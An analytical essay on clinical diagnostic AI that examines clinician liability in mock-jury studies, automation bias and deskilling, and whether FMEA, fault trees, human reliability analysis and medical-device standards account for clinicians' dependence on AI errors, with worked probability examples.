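Hospitals and regulators commonly name the clinician as the safeguard against AI errors. In England, NHS guidance says that a health professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, object that this gives clinicians responsibility without much control. A doctor may not know, for example, that a system is less accurate for some ethnic groups because of its training data. They compare clinicians, who may absorb liability for the system's errors, to a heat sink, which absorbs unwanted heat in a machine.

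The clinician who uses the AI is the easiest person to sue. A patient who blames the software has to prove that it was defective, which is expensive when nobody can fully explain its output. Lawton and colleagues write that under the law of England and Wales, software supplied without hardware may not count as a product. The hospital may pay the damages, but usually on the basis that its clinician was at fault.

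Developers can shift responsibility to clinicians by contract. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a heart-screening tool. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians who use AI as intended, and said that hospitals should be responsible when they require staff to use a product that causes harm. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, says in the same article that US courts are increasingly holding AI companies responsible, so the clinician's position may improve.

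### How mock jurors judge doctors who override AI

In *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published an experiment on what happens when a radiologist disagrees with AI and turns out to be wrong. More than 1,300 members of the public judged two invented malpractice cases, a missed brain bleed and a missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, give these results for the brain bleed:

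| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and its negative results are sometimes wrong (rate given) | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Telling participants the AI's error rate made them more lenient towards radiologists who had overridden it.

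The radiologist was wrong in every version, as one would expect in a malpractice case. A radiologist who correctly dismisses 20 false alarms gets no credit for them in court, because those patients have no reason to sue and jurors see only the flag she should have acted on.

The same team then tested whether the order of reading matters, in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. 74.7% sided with the patient when she had read the scan only once, with the AI's result, compared with 52.9% when she had read it first without AI and then again with it. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also reduce blame when the AI misses something.

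The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions. Reading first without AI may therefore protect the radiologist in court even if it doesn't help the patient. There is little evidence that it makes clinicians less likely to be misled. It also takes time, which a department that has already lengthened its worklists may not have.

Another experiment, on treatment rather than diagnosis, separates the effect of agreeing with AI from the effect of giving standard care. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The average ratings from 1,202 US adults were:

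| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Agreement with the AI raised the rating by about 0.4 points, whichever dose the doctor gave. The study also included 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. When the AI recommended standard care, they too thought rejecting its advice was less reasonable than accepting it. However, the average US rating was above the midpoint of the scale in all four situations, so doctors who overrode the AI looked somewhat less reasonable but still reasonable overall.

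### Fear of blame as a reason to follow AI

These experiments suggest that a clinician who wants to avoid blame should usually agree with the AI. That could increase over-reliance, particularly on flags. A radiologist who thinks a flag is false can protect herself by ordering another scan. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this "defensive medicine" because it raises costs and makes patients anxious. The incentive is stronger at hospitals that store the AI's marks permanently with the images, because a patient's lawyer can later show that the AI flagged the spot. *Radiologist burnout* says some hospitals do this.

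The article also cites a survey in which over half of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. But neither the survey nor the mock juries show that clinicians follow AI more often out of fear of being sued. There are few real precedents, and most doctors may not know how jurors would react. If a well-publicised verdict went against a radiologist who had overridden AI, her colleagues' habits could change quickly, even with the same software and training.

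### Which skills can safely lapse

Doctors have lost skills to technology before without obvious harm. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says that fifteen to twenty years later, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

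van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, make a similar argument about AI. They prefer the term "skill reallocation", because a doctor who spends less effort spotting polyps can spend more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. In their view this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that staff need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

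AI's effect on a clinic's overall adenoma detection rate depends partly on how often clinicians use it. Suppose the rate was 28% before AI was introduced, and is now 34% with AI and 22% without it. Because the gain and the loss are both six percentage points, the overall rate rises only if clinicians use AI in more than half of examinations. The Polish centres used it in about half, and their overall rate fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 24.0% after.

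A misleading AI is harder to plan for, because the clinician needs her own skill to notice the error while the software appears to be working. Chehade's comparison is weaker here, because surgeons could let their open surgery skills lapse once better tools dealt with the complications, but a radiologist can safely lose her skill at spotting small bleeds only if something else catches the ones the AI misses.

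Large studies of AI in routine colonoscopy are encouraging but inconclusive. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that access to AI raised detection among doctors of every skill level, based on more than 334,000 examinations in US veterans' hospitals. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* describes a comparison of 2015–2019 with 2022–2025. Fewer patients developed bowel cancer between examinations in the later period, but much else in medicine had also changed. Both studies also average over all cases, so a gain where the AI works well could hide a loss where it fails.

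To tell whether a loss of skill is harmful, a hospital would have to track for several years how well its staff diagnose without the AI and how many of the AI's errors they catch when using it. It would also need a comparison group without AI, to account for changes in patients and workload. If unaided performance fell but staff caught as many AI errors as before, and the AI was rarely unavailable, the loss would probably be harmless. If they caught fewer errors, patients could be at greater risk even while the hospital's overall detection rate was rising.

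## Why fault trees and FMEA can leave these hazards out

Critics say a hospital can run a careful FMEA before installing diagnostic AI and still overlook over-reliance, misunderstanding and lost uncertainty. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) write in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* that traditional risk analysis does not capture such hazards. They did not test this by running an FMEA or fault tree, and their comparison of safety methods includes neither. Their claim therefore rests on an argument about how the methods work.

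### The argument in four steps

The engineer Nancy Leveson gives the fullest version in *An STPA Primer* (2013). She developed STPA, a rival method, so she has an interest in the outcome. She writes about engineered systems in general, but her argument carries over to diagnosis:

1. Fault trees and FMEA search for failures of components or steps.
2. In some misdiagnoses, every component and step works within its specification.
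3. The harm then comes from the way the AI's advice changes the clinician's judgement, and this influence has no row in the FMEA table and no event in the fault tree.
4. The methods therefore do not lead an analyst to the hazard.

Leveson's reasons are partly historical. When engineers devised fault trees and FMEA, they could remove most design errors by testing, so the main remaining danger was random hardware failure. Operators mostly went wrong by skipping a step or doing it incorrectly. Modern software can meet its requirements exactly and still be unsafe because the requirements are wrong. Human errors aren't random either, because the design of a system shapes them. Leveson calls the resulting accidents, in which no part has failed, component interaction accidents.

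Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), writing about AI in *From Silos to Systems*, likewise object that FMEA and fault trees reduce an accident to a chain of component failures and human errors. One of their case studies is a system that warns of sepsis in premature babies and leaves the final decision to a clinician.

### What counts as a failure

The first premise is true, but it excludes less than it seems to. Health care defines failure more broadly than the kind of breakdown that happens in a pump. According to the *TG100 Implementation Guide* from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, a failure mode occurs when a process step "does not produce the desired outcome". By that definition, if a radiologist reads an unflagged scan carefully, skipping nothing, and still overlooks a bleed, the reading step has failed.

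Whether an FMEA includes these hazards depends largely on which kind a team uses. In a software FMEA, engineers may list only how the server, the classifier and the display could fail. In a healthcare FMEA, the team lists the steps of care, including those that people perform. In a use-focused FMEA, which device makers do as part of usability work, the team lists the user's tasks and asks what the user might fail to notice, misinterpret or do wrongly. The failure "radiologist takes a missing flag for a clean scan" fits easily into a use-focused FMEA but has no obvious place in a software one.

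A healthcare FMEA can still miss over-reliance on the AI. In the version that the US Department of Veterans Affairs published, a team scores each failure's severity and probability, then works through a series of questions. If the team decides that an effective control already exists, it takes that failure no further. A team that counts the radiologist's own reading as an effective control on the AI's errors would therefore stop before asking whether the radiologist relies too heavily on the AI.

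### When every part meets its specification

Whether the second premise holds depends on how the specification is worded. If the specification requires the software to detect 95% of bleeds, the software can miss one and still meet it, but an FMEA team can still list each miss as a failure of the step "software checks scan". Every case of over-reliance includes a wrong output that the team could list this way.

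Misunderstanding and lost uncertainty fit the premise better because they can mislead a clinician even when nothing is wrong with the AI's output. For example, a mammogram score of 80 can correctly show that an image looks more suspicious than most, and a 30% estimate can be well calibrated.

Even for over-reliance, listing the AI's error may lead the team to the wrong remedy. In Yan Chen's mammography study, readers using the AI caught far fewer of the cancers it missed than they had caught unaided. A team that sees the entry "AI misses cancer" might try to improve the software, but the entry doesn't explain why the readers caught fewer of those cancers.

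*A system safety approach to assessing risks in the sepsis treatment process* (Kaya, 2020) states that most accidents in health care result from poor interactions between components rather than from component failures. If so, the second premise would often hold. But the proportion depends on how investigators classify accidents. One investigator might classify a misunderstood handover as an interaction problem, while another might classify it as a failure of the step "hand over patient".

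### Reliance in published analyses

Published FMEAs contradict the third premise, at least for over-reliance. The best examples come from radiotherapy, where AI outlines tumours and organs on a scan and plans the treatment. This is not diagnosis, but clinicians similarly have to judge whether the AI's output is right.

In *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019) analysed the Radiation Planning Assistant, a tool from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. They listed 68 failure modes with 113 causes. The fourth-highest score was for a physician approving a plan without reviewing it comprehensively.

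A second FMEA of the same tool listed 290 failure modes. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* reports that the largest group involved editing, reviewing and uploading the outlines. In one failure mode, staff skip a necessary check because they trust the automated plan too much, which the analysts linked to automation bias.

In a third example, *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow* (De Kerf, Barragán-Montero and colleagues, 2025), eight European centres scored a hypothetical workflow in which people reviewed the plan only at the end. They gave this final review the highest average risk, 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave the software that coordinated the workflow 0.07. *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy*, a systematic review, also found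 the most consistent weaknesses where people and computers interact, particularly under time pressure.

These results don't show that the method alone led the teams to the hazard. The hypothetical workflow had no automated checks, so the final review was the only safeguard and any team would probably have rated it risky. The organisers had also filled in a template with known failure modes before the centres started scoring.

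De Kerf and colleagues also asked for written comments, which contained much of the reasoning about human behaviour. Participants worried that staff would lose the skill to spot subtle errors once they did less of the work themselves. The corresponding table entry was "inadequate segmentation quality", meaning poor outlines. Someone reading only the scores would not learn that staff might become worse at noticing those poor outlines.

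There is less evidence from diagnosis. *Risk inventory and mitigation actions for AI in medical imaging* reports interviews about plans to use stand-alone AI in mammography screening. Participants named automation bias as a risk, and also worried about a badly set threshold and about a lone radiologist overlooking the radiographer's notes on a patient's symptoms. The study was not an FMEA, but it suggests that an FMEA team with the right members could include over-reliance in its analysis.

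### Three ways to miss a hazard

Critics who say that a method misses a hazard may mean any of three things:

- The method cannot express the hazard, because the table or diagram has no place for it.
- The method does not prompt the team to look for the hazard, although there would be a place for it.
- The team records the hazard but gives it a misleading score.

The radiotherapy analyses show that teams can record over-reliance in an FMEA. It is harder to tell whether the method prompts them to look for it, because a published table doesn't show what made someone think of an entry.

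Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, provide some evidence. Their team of physicists, engineers and software developers used four language models to search for failure modes that the two earlier analyses of the Radiation Planning Assistant had not listed. The models proposed 190, of which the team kept 79 as new and relevant. It then scored these itself, and three exceeded 125, a threshold for high risk from an earlier study:

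| New failure mode | Severity × occurrence × detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|
| User skips a check, assuming that the software or a colleague has covered it | 8 × 5 × 9 | 360 |
| Staff silently leave responsibility to others | 8 × 4 × 8 | 256 |
| Nobody has the job of checking the outlines | 6 × 4 × 8 | 192 |

Two groups of users in South Africa found these risks plausible, although they said their own procedures made clear who checks what.

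Two expert teams had examined the tool without listing these problems, which supports the claim that FMEA does not prompt analysts to look for them. But 40 of the 79 new entries were software errors and only 19 were operator errors, so the earlier teams had missed software problems as well as human ones. Any third search might have found more of both. The top entry also resembles the earlier one about automation bias. Nair and colleagues distinguish trusting the plan too much from assuming that it has already been checked, but another team might have treated these as the same failure.

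The team rejected "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions" as not meaningful, a category for entries that were too vague to act on or implausible for this tool. But a junior doctor doubting the AI and keeping quiet is a realistic hazard in diagnosis. An FMEA entry normally needs a definite step and a safeguard, and hesitation can occur at any step, so a team may think of such a hazard and still leave it out.

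### Scores that assume a working check

Scoring can work well even for human behaviour. Kisling and colleagues scored the physician's incomplete review 3 for occurrence, 10 for severity and 10 for detectability, giving a risk priority number of 300. They estimated that a programme of automated and guided manual checks would lower the average risk priority number from 91 to 68, but the incomplete review would stay at 300 and move up to second place. The analysis correctly showed that the new checks could not replace the physician.

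Even so, the occurrence score of 3 was an informed guess. The team could base its scores for planning-algorithm errors on tests on about 500 patient scans, but it had no such tests of how often physicians review a plan inadequately.

Detectability is even harder to judge, because it depends on what people do when they are supposed to check. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues tested this by planting errors in cases for the Radiation Planning Assistant (*Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, 2023). They told participants that their task was to evaluate the system's usability, and did not mention that some cases might contain errors.

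In one test, the researchers deleted ten slices from the outline of a treatment target. The FMEA had given this hazard a middling detectability score of 5, and the researchers expected a warning about large edits to make the deletion easier to notice, but every physicist in the final round missed it. They explained that they saw the approval step as a way to move the case forward and did not consider judging outlines part of their job, so nobody was making the check that the score relied on.

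The same table lists a hazard labelled "automation bias", in which the AI outlines the target wrongly and the user approves the outline. It scored 5 × 9 × 6 = 270, the highest of the seven hazards chosen for testing. The researchers tested it least, dropping it after the first physicist's session because they learned that physicians, not physicists, would review the target. The table also contains arithmetic errors. For example, it gives the missing slices a risk priority number of 120, but their scores of 4, 3 and 5 multiply to 60.

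A single detectability score can also hide large differences between people. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) had five physicists review 20 automated plans, four of which had the wrong safety margin around the treatment target. The researchers had entered the wrong margins to imitate a user's mistake, so these were not AI errors. Two physicists missed all four. The other three caught all four but correctly cleared only 13%, 31% and 63% of the correct plans. No score from 1 to 10 describes this well, because two reviewers found the errors very hard to detect and the other three caught them only with many false alarms.

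Detectability can also fall as the AI becomes more accurate. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* points out that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so clinicians become less able to catch the errors that remain. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system is usually reliable, they have several tasks at once and their shift is ending.

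Suppose a team scores a missed bleed at 8 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 4 for detectability, which multiply to 192. An update to the AI makes misses rarer, so the team lowers occurrence to 3 and the product falls to 96. If radiologists respond by checking less carefully, detectability might really be 7 and the product 168. Most of the apparent improvement would then come from an outdated assumption about how carefully radiologists check. Multiplying error probabilities in a fault tree can cause the same problem, because the clinician's checking can depend on the AI's accuracy.

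### Which criticism applies to which hazard

| Hazard | Cannot express it | Does not prompt the team | Misleading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | No | Partly: teams list skipped checks more readily than swayed judgement | Yes |
| Misunderstanding | No | Yes for an FMEA of software, less so for a use-focused one | Likely, because data are scarce |
| Lost uncertainty | Partly | Yes | Likely, because the loss is spread over several steps |

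An FMEA entry for over-reliance typically describes a check that someone skipped or did badly. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the radiologists rated every image themselves, yet they were usually wrong when the suggested category was wrong. A team that thinks only of skipped checks may add a reminder or a second signature, but neither is likely to help a radiologist who looked carefully and was swayed by the AI's answer. The team can list "wrong advice sways a careful reader", but only if someone on the team knows that this happens.

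A team analyzing the step "software displays score" would naturally ask whether the score could be missing, late, or attached to the wrong patient. It might overlook a misunderstanding, such as the radiologist misreading a correct score, unless it had listed "radiologist interprets score" as a separate step. A use-focused FMEA includes that step, but the team still has to guess which misreadings are likely, and designers may find it hard to see their own display as a newcomer would. Court and colleagues included "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" in the names of the outlines in half of their plans. This did not help the physicists, possibly because they did not expect to find that information in a name.

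Lost uncertainty is the most difficult of the three for both methods. In the hypothetical case from earlier, software estimated a 30% chance of a bleed but raised no flag, and the patient went home. Fault trees can include ordinary conditions as well as failures, so an analyst could draw the case like this:

```
Patient with a bleed goes home                        [AND]
├── software estimates 30%, below its 50% threshold
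├── radiologist writes "no definite bleed"
└── emergency physician reads this as "no bleed"
```

All three events at the bottom of the tree are normal behaviour. An analyst who already knew what happened could include them, but one who worked down from the top looking for failures would have little reason to. The tree also can't show that the missing flag made the radiologist somewhat more confident, or that the doubt shrank at each stage, because its events either happen or don't.

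In an FMEA, the same loss would be spread over three steps, perhaps in separate analyses by the software company, the radiology department and the emergency department. Each step might get a low score because it seems harmless by itself. A team could instead write one entry, "the AI's uncertainty does not reach the doctor who decides", and score that. But to think of that entry, someone would have to trace the 30% estimate from the software to the decision to send the patient home.

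### What the rules already require

One objection to the whole argument is that medical device makers must already consider how people will use their products. ISO 14971, the risk management standard, covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the maker did not intend but that could result from predictable human behaviour. It also requires makers to identify hazards in both normal and fault conditions, so a company that looked only for breakdowns would not meet the standard.

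IEC 62366-1, the standard on usability engineering, deals with use error, which is an action or failure to act that leads to a different result from the one the maker intended or the user expected. Makers must identify possible use errors and test the finished design with users. It is less clear how the standard applies when a radiologist reviews an unflagged scan carefully and wrongly agrees with the software. Nobody intended that result, but she followed the maker's instructions.

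The standards bodies AAMI and BSI have also published a guide, 34971, on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It discusses users who trust a system too much. Hagiwara and colleagues describe guidance from these bodies as mainly about robustness, fairness and data quality, but they cite a 2020 white paper that predates the guide.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias. Providers of high-risk AI must enable the people who oversee it to interpret its output correctly and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). For high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, the new start date is 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).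 Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists medical devices in this group and gives the previous date as 2 August 2027.

The US FDA revised its guidance on decision support software on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance explains which software the FDA does not count as a medical device. Image classifiers remain medical devices because software that analyses medical images can't qualify for this exemption, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes.

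Other decision support can be exempt if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports the FDA's view that software for time-critical decisions may not meet this condition. The FDA has not made clear which decisions count as time-critical. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* links the policy to the FDA's concern that automation bias is more likely when clinicians lack time to consider other information. Automation bias therefore affects whether the FDA regulates a product as a device, but the guidance does not provide a way to test whether a particular product causes it.

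### A duty to consider reliance and a way to find it

The rules require manufacturers to consider users' reliance on the output, but they don't resolve the criticism that FMEA and fault trees fail to prompt a team to look for it. ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer choose the technique, and its accompanying guidance includes both methods. A company could write one entry, "user relies too much on output", add a warning to the manual and do nothing further.

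Such a warning would probably achieve little. Court and colleagues ranked remedies by likely effectiveness and put user guides last, because many users don't read manuals in full. Even clinicians who read a warning may not act on it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice after being told the system was unreliable.

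Some developers may not know the standards well enough to apply them. Sujan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, interviewed 26 patients, hospital staff, developers and regulators about an AI-controlled infusion pump. They concluded that safety work on AI focuses too much on technology, and that developers need to be more aware of existing standards. The interviews took place in 2019, before the guide on machine learning appeared, so developers' awareness may have improved.

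User testing under IEC 62366-1 comes closest to finding reliance problems, provided the test includes misleading AI output. If the AI is right in every test case, a user who accepts all of its output will pass.

The tests by Nealon and colleagues show how planted errors can help. In one test, two of the four trainee doctors failed to notice that a treatment request specified the wrong lymph nodes. The researchers rearranged the information by side of the body, and five new trainees then caught every planted error. In another test, a radiation therapist pointed out every error aloud but, distracted by her surroundings, approved all the scans anyway. The researchers took the planted errors from an FMEA, so the two techniques complemented each other. But they chose only errors that had happened before and that they could simulate. Such a short session would also not reveal hazards that develop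 over months of use, such as a gradual loss of skill.

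## When the clinician's check depends on the AI's error

To score how detectable an AI error is, a team has to estimate how often clinicians would catch it. Few hospitals have that figure. Using the error rate of clinicians who work without AI instead can greatly underestimate how often they would miss the AI's errors, because clinicians may find the same cases hard as the AI does and may abandon a right answer after seeing the AI's wrong one.

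### A worked analysis of AI in imaging

In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) apply FMEA and a fault tree to a simple imaging workflow. A scanner produces an image, the AI marks possible tumours, and physicians interpret the result and choose a treatment. The paper follows the method that the American Association of Physicists in Medicine recommended to radiotherapy departments. Its scores are only illustrations, and it warns readers not to reuse them.

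The highest score goes to a "non-robust" model, whose output can change sharply after a small change in the image. To demonstrate this, the team added barely visible noise to CT scans, and a model's outline of the liver became clearly worse. This failure mode gets 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detectability, so its risk priority number is 3 × 8 × 10 = 240.

The fault tree then adds the physicians. The relevant part looks like this:

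```
Wrong prescription because of an AI error     [AND]
├── AI output is wrong or incomplete
└── physicians do not notice the error
```

Because both events have to happen, Mercolli and colleagues say that a hospital could lower the detectability score when it repeats the FMEA, provided its checks on interpretation and prescribing stop faulty output. For example, if the score fell from 10 to 3, the risk priority number would fall from 240 to 72.

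They recommend several barriers, since physicians would otherwise be the only one between an AI error and the patient. One is regular in-house testing on a set of images that includes corrupted and deliberately altered data. A hospital could repeat these tests after every software update. The tests are useful partly because they don't depend on a physician noticing anything during a busy clinic.

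The paper gives no probabilities for its fault tree, so the lower detectability score rests on the assumption that physicians would notice most errors. The same assumption appears elsewhere in the FMEA. In the step where physicians interpret the results, "faulty ML output" has a detectability score of only 2. On the paper's scale, a 1 means that fewer than one failure in 10,000 escapes notice, and a 10 means that more than one in five do.

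### What multiplication assumes

Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and clinicians without AI are wrong in 29.2%, as the physicians were in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues. In 10,000 cases the AI makes 500 errors. An analyst who multiplies the two probabilities gets:

0.05 × 0.292 = 0.0146, or 146 cases in 10,000

By this calculation, clinicians catch 354 of the 500 AI errors and miss 146, or 29.2%. Even at this optimistic miss rate, the detectability score would stay at 10, because the rate is more than one in five.

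The multiplication is correct only if the two errors are independent, so that clinicians are wrong as often on the AI's 500 errors as on any other cases. The rule that always holds is:

P(both wrong) = P(AI wrong) × P(clinician wrong, given that the AI is wrong)

The AND gate itself is therefore sound. The mistake is to use the clinician's ordinary error rate for the last term.

### Cases that are hard for both

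A faint tumour in dense breast tissue is difficult for software and radiologists alike. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out the consequences for a radiologist who reads mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas. Even if the two search the image separately, the probability that both miss a cancer is:

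P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(radiologist misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how strongly cases that are difficult for the software tend to be difficult for the radiologist too. It is zero if there is no such tendency, and negative if the radiologist is especially good at the cases that the software misses. Strigini and colleagues did not expect it to be zero. They also raise the possibility that a designer should sometimes choose less accurate software if its misses overlap less with the radiologist's.

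An invented example shows how large the effect can be. The overall error rates are the same as before, but 1,000 of the 10,000 cases are hard:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| AI error rate | 2% | 32% | 5% |
| AI errors | 180 | 320 | 500 |
| Clinician's error rate without AI | 25% | 67% | 29.2% |
| AI errors on which the clinician is also wrong | 45 | 214 | 259 |

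The clinician in this example never sees the AI's output, yet 259 errors per 10,000 cases get past both the AI and the clinician, instead of the 146 expected if their failures were independent. The covariance between their failures is 0.0259 − 0.0146 = 0.0113.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions to simulate a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. The second person was wrong in 29% of cases where the AI was right and the first person wrong, but in 53% of cases where the AI was wrong and the first person right. AI advice can't explain the difference, because neither person had seen the AI's answer. Only four of the datasets were medical, however, and in one of the others, on fake hotel reviews, people did little better than chance.

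### Advice that changes the clinician's mind

Wrong advice can also overturn a right answer. In the dermatology study, physicians abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that the AI contradicted with a wrong one, or 35.4%. If the same happened in the example with 500 AI errors, clinicians would start with 146 wrong answers and 354 right ones, then abandon about 125 of the right ones:

146 + 0.354 × 354 ≈ 271

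Clinicians would then be wrong on 54% of the AI's errors instead of 29%. The study's 95% confidence interval for the 35.4% corresponds to about 220 to 320 wrong answers.

The calculation assumes that clinicians who would have been wrong without the AI would still be wrong after receiving wrong advice from it, and that the cases the AI gets wrong are of average difficulty.

The study's counts make it possible to check both assumptions. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Physicians had answered 44 of these wrongly before seeing any advice, and none of the 44 ended up right, which supports the assumption that such errors persist. But the AI tended to be wrong on cases that physicians also found harder. Their initial answers were wrong in 48% of the decisions where the AI was wrong (44 of 92), compared with 27% of those where it was right (171 of 644).

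After the advice, physicians were wrong in 61 of the 92 decisions, or 66%. For 500 AI errors, that comes to about 332:

| What the calculation allows for | Final answers wrong, out of 500 AI errors |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 146 |
| Harder cases only | 239 |
| Changed minds only | 271 |
| Harder cases and changed minds | 332 |

Multiplying the AI's error rate by the clinician's would have predicted fewer than half of the cases in which both were wrong. About half of the difference arises because some cases are hard for both, and the other half because the AI's wrong answer changes the clinician's mind. These causes call for different remedies. Hiding the AI's answer until the clinician has made a final decision would prevent changed minds but would not help with cases that are hard for both.

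Berger and colleagues recommend that kind of separation, with a second person to settle disagreements. This approach was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. In those cases, people who had answered correctly before receiving the AI's advice kept their answer 80% of the time, whereas the second person sided against the AI only 47% of the time. Separation improved overall accuracy because the AI was usually right and people who received its advice ignored it too often. A hospital that adopted separation mainly to catch AI errors could be disappointed. Judging by these datasets, it would also need a second person for 22% to 49% of cases.

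### The reply from human reliability analysis

Safety engineers can answer the charge that their methods assume independence by pointing to human reliability analysis, which estimates how often people make errors in particular tasks and has dealt with dependence for decades. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) among the field's main methods. The THERP handbook, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), covers conditional probabilities and dependence among its basic terms.

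In THERP, the analyst judges how strongly one error affects the next, chooses one of five levels, and uses the matching formula to adjust the error probability p. With p = 0.292, the results are:

| Dependence | Formula | Adjusted error rate | Out of 500 AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 29.2% | 146 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) ÷ 20 | 32.7% | 164 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) ÷ 7 | 39.3% | 197 |
| High | (1 + p) ÷ 2 | 64.6% | 323 |
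| Complete | 1 | 100% | 500 |

The formula for moderate dependence treats the second error as certain in one case out of seven and keeps its usual probability in the other six. The formula for high dependence treats the second error as certain in half the cases.

An analyst who chose high dependence would have come very close to the 332 that the dermatology study implies. Choosing moderate dependence would have given a figure about 135 too low. The formulas do not indicate which level suits a given AI tool. THERP's creators set the five levels largely by judgement, for people carrying out successive tasks in a nuclear plant, and recommended revising them as data became available.

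THERP also allows only for dependence that makes the second error more likely. Wrong advice can make that error less likely, as the AI's false alarms did in Yan Chen's mammography study.

Teamwork is also difficult to analyse. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) criticises established methods of human reliability analysis for treating performance as the work of a single operator, with no built-in way to represent how team members affect each other. In a hospital, an AI error can pass through a radiologist's report to an emergency physician.

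### Conditional probabilities in a fault tree

A fault tree can represent dependence without THERP. The analyst defines the second event as "clinician does not notice, given that the AI is wrong" and uses a measured probability for it. With the 66% from the dermatology study, the AND gate gives 0.05 × 0.66 = 0.033, or about 330 cases in 10,000.

Strigini and colleagues took a similar approach. They first drew a model in which the software and the radiologist search for cancers separately and the radiologist then judges whatever either has found. They doubted that radiologists really work in separate steps or judge a spot the same way whether or not the software has marked it. They therefore replaced it with a simpler model:

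P(clinician wrong) = P(clinician wrong, given AI right) × P(AI right) + P(clinician wrong, given AI wrong) × P(AI wrong)

This equation also includes the cases in which the AI helps. In the dermatology study, physicians with AI were wrong in about 10% of decisions when the AI was right and 66% when it was wrong. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases, they would make about 1,320 errors in 10,000 cases, compared with about 2,760 without it. A fault tree that contains only the AI's errors leaves out this benefit.

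### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network shows which variables directly influence which others. For each variable, a table gives its probabilities for every combination of the variables that influence it. The example with easy and hard cases needs three arrows:

```
difficulty of the case  →  AI output
difficulty of the case  →  final diagnosis
AI output               →  final diagnosis
```

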